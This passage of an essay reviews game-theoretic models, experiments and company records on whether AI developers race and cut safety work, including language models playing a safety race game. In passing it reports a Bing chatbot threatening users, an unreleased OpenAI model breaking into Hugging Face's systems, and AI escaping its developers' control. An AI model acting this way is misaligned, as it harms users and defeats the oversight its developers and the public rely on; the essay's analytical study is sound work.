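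Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, collecting some returns from ordinary AI along the way. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If countries can't react to each other, restraint is stable when

h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) − c]

is smaller than the extra return that a country earns in each round from joint restraint, compared with accelerating alone. If the quantity in square brackets is 10, the extra return must be above 0.53 when h is 5%, and above 10 when h is 50%. Accelerating alone might well bring in more money in the meantime, and then this condition fails. But if each country threatens to accelerate for good after any breach, and AGI is distant enough, joint restraint only has to pay better each round than joint acceleration. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems far away. As it gets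 closer, a country that breaks the agreement has less time left in which to be punished.

In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less optimistic about repetition. Root models the US and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage, and finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium in a single round. In the model, "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

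### Keeping pace with safety

Real developers can also vary their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk never falls as the firm gets further above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

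"Pacing" means moving along the threshold at speed g. We can find when joint pacing beats joint racing by considering two equal firms at the threshold, each with a current profit of 1. If a firm discounts the future at rate r, a profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) in total.

- If both firms pace, capabilities grow at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β), and there is no danger. Each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
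- If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good if its denominator is no larger, r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. In the full model, the danger can increase as the firms race further ahead of safety, so λ is the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the changing one.

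If the effective hazard is below this level, pacing can't last. A firm that races from a tie will always be at the frontier, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Racing therefore guarantees it at least the value of joint racing, which is more than pacing offers.

A second cutoff determines whether racing is also stable. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the firm slows to the pace of safety for a while, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's speed doesn't change, so β doesn't affect the choice. Racing is therefore an equilibrium as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α.

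| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is 0.9 and r = 3, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. It would be right to keep racing against this rival, even though both firms would be better off if they both paced.

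The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the pace of safety research. This result is more hopeful than the risk compensation in other models.

The firms in this model care only about their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would be willing to pace at lower levels of danger. But the model also assumes that they start close enough to the threshold. AI that is already too advanced stays dangerous during a pause, so if safety is far behind, a leader that paused would face considerable risk for a long time while safety caught up. The leader then prefers to keep racing, which suggests that an agreement would be easier to reach early.

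### What rivals can see

Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this to the model by letting each firm see its rival's capabilities only after a lag L. A firm that secretly starts racing then builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the first firm, so the lead is permanent.

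In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard once AI passes the safety threshold, the lag can be at most 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 units when it is 0.6. In one unit of time, a racing firm whose rival stands still multiplies its profits by about seven. Below a hazard of 0.5, pacing doesn't last however short the lag is, and at 1 or above it lasts however long the lag is. Firms in the middle region could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, observe their internal models and report on them.

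Fudenberg and Koh study a simpler decision in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both will stop by the time the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress. In one example, firms that don't compete for market share stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, while firms that do may continue beyond that point but still stop by the time it reaches 0.8.

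Racing may be rational for two rival firms if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on unaware, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both may stop too late because each is waiting for the other.

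Firms may also doubt that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider a setting where rational firms would stop immediately if their rival did, but each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

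A modest improvement in monitoring could do harm. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. The two papers agree, however, that very fast and reliable monitoring helps.

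### If the rival will deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when the race is under way and both sides are close to deploying AGI. Suppose that deployment costs I, that a safe AGI is worth W to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and that either side's AGI would cause a catastrophe with probability p. The expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − p)W − p|D| − I
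- Letting the rival deploy first: −p|D|

The expected loss from a catastrophe, p|D|, is the same in both cases and cancels out, so deploying first is better if W is above I/(1 − p), however terrible a catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if W is above (I + p|D|)/(1 − p). The paper's "suicide region" lies between these two values. With p = 20%, I = 10 and |D| = 200, the region runs from W = 12.5 to W = 62.5. Doubling |D| to 400 raises the upper end to 112.5 but doesn't change the lower end.

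This result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the second payoff would be 0 and neither side would deploy below 62.5. In its comparison with the RAND model, the paper acknowledges that it treats the rival's acceleration as the default and not as a choice that one might influence. In the essay's game, this amounts to looking only at the column where B builds, where building is always the better response. The paper therefore largely assumes its conclusion that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work.

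The paper makes the same assumption when it predicts that "warning shots", which are AI disasters too small to threaten humanity's existence, will have little effect on the race because the harm from a catastrophe cancels out. But in the build-or-pause game, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a disaster that raised both sides' estimate of p from 5% to 20% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

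The paper describes two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could make only the deploying side liable for a catastrophe, so that the harm would no longer cancel out. The liability would have to be twice |D|, or 400 in the example, to match what would be best for both sides together, and nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. A smaller liability would still raise the value at which deployment becomes attractive, as long as the regulator collected the money in advance. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, which would narrow the gap between coming first and second. In the example, the loser would have to receive 44% of the prize.

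Verification has mixed effects in this model too. A leader that can confirm its rival is far behind has time to make its AGI safer. But a side that can see its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, so the trailing side has less to fear.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would impose a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In their model, a state gets 1 if it wins and the AI is safe, 1 − w if its rival wins and the AI is safe, and −C if there is a catastrophe. The winner's advantage, w, is 1 if the winner takes everything. The winner's AI is safe with probability s = 0.85 if the winner raced, and is certain to be safe if it paused. Racing improves a state's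 chances of winning against a rival that pauses, most of all when small differences in capability decide the outcome.

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and let b be the advantage from racing, which is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too if

C ≥ w(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause if

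C ≥ s·w(e^b − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following minimum costs of catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (w = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (w = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (w = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

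Below the lower value, both states race, and above the higher one, both pause. In between, either outcome is stable and the states need to trust each other. A capability gap can produce a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses and its rival races. With w = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader will probably win even if it is careful, while its rival can win only by taking risks.

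In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can have good reason to pause alone, which is never true in the essay's game. The difference again comes from the meaning of "pause". A state that pauses in the essay's game gives up superintelligence, whereas in this model it continues with maximum precautions and may still finish first, which would prevent its rival's more dangerous AI from deciding the outcome. This makes restraint look like much less of a sacrifice. At a 15% risk, the essay's game becomes a stag hunt only if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in the first row of the table. A moratorium that actually stopped development would be closer to the essay's version, so the lower figures probably overstate how easily self-interest could support one.

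Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful. They point to warnings from experts, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This evidence suggests that people are worried, but it doesn't show how leaders weigh a catastrophe against winning the race, and a government can fund a safety institute while racing.

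### Disagreement about the danger

Most of these models assume that both sides agree on the risk. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and B at 20%, and that both value winning at 1 and a catastrophe at −9. A expects to gain 0.5 by building while B pauses, so A builds whatever B does. B knows this and builds too, because B expects to lose 1.8 by building and 2.6 by pausing. The less worried side therefore decides the outcome for both. The same thing happens if A privately agrees with B about the risk but B doesn't believe it. An agreement can hold only if each side is worried and knows that the other is too.

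*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that cooperation with China should be possible in theory, based on AI company leaders' own estimates of the risk. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". But 10% is exactly the crossover if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the leaders didn't say in these statements how they would compare the two. Their statements also don't show what the Chinese government believes.

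A more dangerous disagreement arises when each side thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The loss from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out in the preemption model. Suppose a side believes that its own AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30% chance. With |D| = 200, it expects to prevent a loss of 20 by deploying first. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would deploy even if the AGI had no economic value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "saviour premium". Both sides can hold this belief at once, and the worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more urgently each wants to be first.

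### Private gains and a loser's AI

W and D measure what the decision-maker stands to gain and lose, which may be very different from the interests of a country or of humanity. In the discussion below the essay, a reader points out that superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living for a very long time. Someone who cares mostly about living longer might want superintelligence built soon, whoever builds it.

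Suppose we change the game slightly, so that a leader personally gains 1 by winning and 0.5 by losing, because the medical benefits would spread, and a catastrophe is worth −9. The leader now prefers joint building to joint pausing if p is below 7.7%. If both leaders feel this way, they face no dilemma and have no reason to negotiate, though the people they put at risk might want them to pause. Between 7.7% and 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% it is a stag hunt as before. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election may choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run.

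Finally, the essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's AI might also escape control, a side that joins the race adds to the danger. Suppose that the loser's AI, when the winner's is safe, causes a catastrophe with probability kp, where k is between 0 and 1. Joining a rival's race then improves A's position by W on average, but adds an expected loss of kp|D|, and both matter only if the rival's AI would have been safe. So A should pause even if B builds when

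kp|D| > W.

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the loser's AI is as dangerous as the winner's (k = 1), pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does when p is above 11%. Neither side then needs assurance that the other will pause. The game is a stag hunt only when p is between 10% and 11%. If the loser's AI is half as dangerous as the winner's, the 11% threshold rises to 22%.

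So the argument that one may as well race because others will race anyway holds only if an extra racer adds little to the danger. That is plausible in the crowded markets where Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find firms racing at a loss, but less plausible when the extra racer is the second of two superpowers. A loser's AI could still do harm unless the winner's AI were powerful enough to stop it, and nobody knows whether it would be.

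### Conditions for racing and restraint

| Condition | Favours racing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of catastrophe | Small compared with the prize | Large compared with the prize |
| Meaning of restraint | Giving up the prize | Developing carefully, with a chance of winning |
| Rival's plans | It will build whatever happens | It will hold back if others do |
| Beliefs about the danger | One side thinks it is small, or seems to | Both think it is large, and each knows that the other does |
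| Beliefs about whose AI is safer | Each side trusts only its own | Both expect similar risks |
| Sight of a rival's progress | Late, or limited to released products | Fast, and including internal models |
| State of safety research | Slow, or already far behind | Fast, and close to the frontier |
| Arrival of AGI | Soon, leaving little time to punish cheating | Distant |
| Division of the prize | Winner takes all | Shared with the loser |
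| Decision-makers' interests | They gain personally from early AGI | They bear the losses that others would suffer |
| Danger from the loser's AI | None | Close to that from the winner's |

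## Do people take more risk when they compete in experiments?

Game theory predicts what developers would do if they chose well, given known payoffs. Experiments can test part of this, because researchers can fix the payoffs and watch what people choose. The most relevant experiment so far adapts a race game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which used the game to study when governments should regulate AI development.

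### A race in which cutting corners is faster

In this game, two developers need W rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Each round, they choose between safe development, which costs c, and unsafe development, which costs nothing extra and is s times as fast. They share a small market benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize B, or half of it if they tie. A developer that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that plays unsafe half the time does so with probability p/2. Each round, an unsafe developer may also get caught and earn nothing.

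Han and colleagues analyse the game with evolutionary game theory. Many developers race in pairs. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer switches to the strategy of another who has earned more, so nobody has to calculate a best reply.

Suppose that the race is short, so the prize matters much more than the income from each round. The average payoffs per round, as multiples of B/W, are then:

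- Both safe: 1/2 each
- One safe and one unsafe: 0 for the safe developer and (1 − p)s for the unsafe one
- Both unsafe: (1 − p)s/2 each

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But the strategy that spreads is roughly the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Unsafe development passes this test if

(1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2 > 1/2, or p < 1 − 1/(3s).

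If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and the developers are better off. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play spreads even though they would all do better by being safe. Above 78%, safe play spreads. As the number of teams rises above two, the middle range extends upwards until the safe range disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins.

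In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and safe strategies do well in most conditions. Han and colleagues also find cases where developers are too cautious and regulators should encourage risk-taking. But they judge this only by the developers' own payoffs. Even in a version with shared disasters, only the participants in the race share them. The model therefore can't show that the public would benefit from unsafe development at a risk of, say, 30%.

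How common unsafe play is also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate the same game on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe play is much less common there than when everyone competes with everyone. Giving every developer the same small number of rivals hardly changes it. This is mildly encouraging for the wider AI industry, but the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so the original model probably fits them better.

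### The experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants played in anonymous pairs, with each person playing a technology company. Before each choice, they could see both companies' previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

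A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But winners and tied players, unlike losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe.

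Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* what an evolutionary model of this game predicts when developers respond fairly strongly to payoffs. The table compares those predictions with what people did from the second round on. It also gives each player's expected earnings in an average race if both always make the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Earnings, both always safe | Earnings, both always unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
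|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when they could lose a lot by doing so, but they didn't respond to the level of risk as the model predicts. The model came close to the data only when the researchers assumed much more random behaviour and a weak response to payoffs.

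The model may also leave out an important temptation to be slightly less careful than the rival, because it allows only four fixed strategies. Against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win. Even at the 90% level, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for a tie. The rival then has the same reason to make two unsafe choices, and so on. This resembles the race to the bottom in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and it could explain why so many people played unsafe at the highest risk.

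The researchers predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that their taste for gambling would affect how often they played unsafe, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of unsafe play might reflect the lower risk or the group's different make-up, since 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the group facing 60% risk. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits, the difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant.

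### Copying a rival and falling behind

The two main findings come from exploratory analysis, which means that the researchers looked for patterns after their original hypotheses had failed.

The more convincing finding is that people responded to their rival's last move. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

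The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). This would turn a 50% chance into 57%. A one-step gap means that one player has made two more unsafe choices than the other. But the effect is not statistically significant without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also reverses for players who had just played unsafe themselves, and it doesn't appear in the average over all situations. Players get ahead in this game by playing unsafe, so the leaders tend to be the less careful players. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, but the experiment gives only slight evidence of one.

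Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some people may have played unsafely for the slightly higher pay per round, or out of carelessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reviews earlier experiments on contests and reports that people often take greater risks when this improves their standing relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes more of the prize. The effect varies with the contest's rules and with participants' gender and past results.

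The experiment also leaves out the harm that one developer's risks can do to others. Players risked only their own earnings, and a company that lost the race was safe. Real developers might take more risk than these players because others would bear much of the harm. On the other hand, the players had no customers, regulators or reputation to consider, couldn't talk to their rival, and had two minutes to make each decision with a few pounds at stake. A company's board might well behave differently. Since the researchers chose the payoffs, the results can't show that AI development rewards cutting corners in this way. They do suggest that if it does, many people will cut corners, and that one company's recklessness could encourage another's.

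### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People did so 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. All of them faced the same payoffs, so payoffs alone are a poor guide to how often a particular player will make unsafe choices.

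People varied much more than any single model. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play in the races. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but half its races fitted none of the eleven patterns, so a model can match people's average rate of unsafe play without playing the way they do.

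The best predictor of a player's next choice was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It played unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it mostly played safe at the middle level. If so, it got the higher joint payoff at every level, which people did not. But it was playing against itself, and cooperation is easier with a rival that makes the same choices.

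Changing the prompt's short description of the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the most daring raised the models' unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points. In people, a measured taste for gambling had almost no relation to unsafe play. The models were probably following the description as an instruction, which makes them poor stand-ins for human executives.

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Most of the theory predicts that unsafe play rises steadily with the number of competitors, but neither model showed this pattern. This is weak evidence against the theory, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level,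 and adding companies also changed the payoffs.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The researchers didn't report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, some of which are much more capable.

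### Playing companies and governments

Role-playing exercises are less controlled, but they let people negotiate, spy, form alliances and break promises. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the best-known one, *Intelligence Rising*. Its designers wanted to explore possible futures and educate the players. Usually 8 to 12 people divide into four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity. It can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses. When a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually decides whether that AI is safe.

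*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The players were better informed than the volunteers in the experiment, but not all were experts. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

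When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often put off their own safety research until they were close to the most advanced AI. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

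No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. At least one team championed safety in nearly every game, and some players paused development at an earlier stage, which often led to better outcomes. This fits the theoretical result that restraint is easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away.

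These findings depend heavily on the three facilitators, who helped to design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the racing also comes from the game's rules, which make companies race ahead unless governments act early. Teams playing China tended to take safety seriously, but most players were European or American, so this is weak evidence about the Chinese government.

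Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. Teams may also refuse to delay because deployment comes at the end of the game. They may never get another turn if they wait, and if they take a reckless gamble, they face the result for only a few minutes. Facilitators could test this by letting some games continue for several turns after the first deployment.

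## Have AI companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

In *Intelligence Rising*, players who ran technology companies often put off safety research until late in the game. The record of real companies is harder to interpret, because a company can hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals. In each case we need to know whether the company lowered a standard, and whether competition made it do so. A company's own explanation, written privately at the time, is the best evidence of the cause. Staff accounts are less reliable, because employees see only part of a company and may have grievances. The order of launches shows very little, because AI companies release models so often that every launch follows someone else's.

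### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly because false or offensive answers could hurt the company's reputation. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its ethical reviews of new products.

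That March, two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch of Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people told the New York Times that the reviewers' director had removed their recommendation from the report. The director said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the report. Google released Bard later that month, calling it an experiment.

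Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February. Within days the chatbot threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The newspaper later obtained an internal email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

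This is very direct evidence of motive. But the standards concerned accuracy and offensiveness, and the harm was mostly embarrassment. Google had also been cautious partly to protect its very profitable search business. After ChatGPT came out, holding back looked riskier for the business than releasing.

### Less time for testing at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to draw attention away from Google, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. The staff judged the model safe enough to release, but according to people familiar with the project, a later analysis found that its persuasiveness exceeded OpenAI's internal limit. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been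 stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to test its new model, o3, whereas testers had spent six months on GPT-4. The story cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the testing was less thorough and had fewer resources, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

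An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's safety practices as "really rigorous" and suggested that the reports of reduced testing weren't "very fair", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI said it spent the six months after training making GPT-4 safer and better aligned, which involves more than testing. It announced o3 in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to apply for early access then, although the version it released in April was different. The few days may therefore cover only the last stage of a longer process.

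Testing might also have become faster without becoming worse. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI pointed to automation. OpenAI's safety rules from the same month, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explain that new reasoning methods can improve a model with less training than before, so the company can release better models more often. OpenAI therefore wants automated tests that can keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" by experts to check that those tests still work.

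Automated tests are good for finding dangers that testers already know about, but less good for finding new ones. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The *Preparedness Framework* requires automated tests for every covered model, but an internal group of company leaders decides whether a model also needs a deep dive. Time pressure could affect that decision without anyone breaking a rule. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how many expert hours it spends on each model and how many serious problems it finds only after release.

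### Safety documents that came late or never

Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model that describes how they tested it and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

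A company may have tested a model even if it published no safety report. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety, and that it had published no model card because the release was experimental. Still, these cases show companies giving release priority over publication, even though several had promised governments that they would report on the safety of important new models. The cases provide little evidence that competition was the reason, because writing up finished tests takes far less work than running them, and a company might neglect it even without rivals. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

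### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Written policies are more useful evidence because some of them mention competitors. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers AI that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires stronger protections as a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement reach "High" and then "Critical" levels.

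Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what to do if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

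The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Suppose that developer A's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, B's block 95% and C's block 80%. If A and B both had this clause, C's release could allow them to fall almost to 80%, but no further. C couldn't use the clause to go lower, because no rival would be less careful. The clause stops developers that follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for all of them. If C has no such clause and keeps cutting, A and B may follow.

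The condition about overall risk is stricter than it looks, at least for some dangers. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's unprotected model may gain little from a second. But each model that acts against its developer's intentions adds a separate danger. If two such systems each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%, nearly double the risk from one system. OpenAI applies the clause to both misuse and loss of control, though it makes much more sense for misuse.

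Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because the *Preparedness Framework* tells its internal safety group to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary review, and the three conditions don't apply.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but that isn't evidence that it has done so. Some changes in the April 2025 version also had no obvious link to competition. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the area where GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded its limit, because it decided these risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported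 that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. But in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

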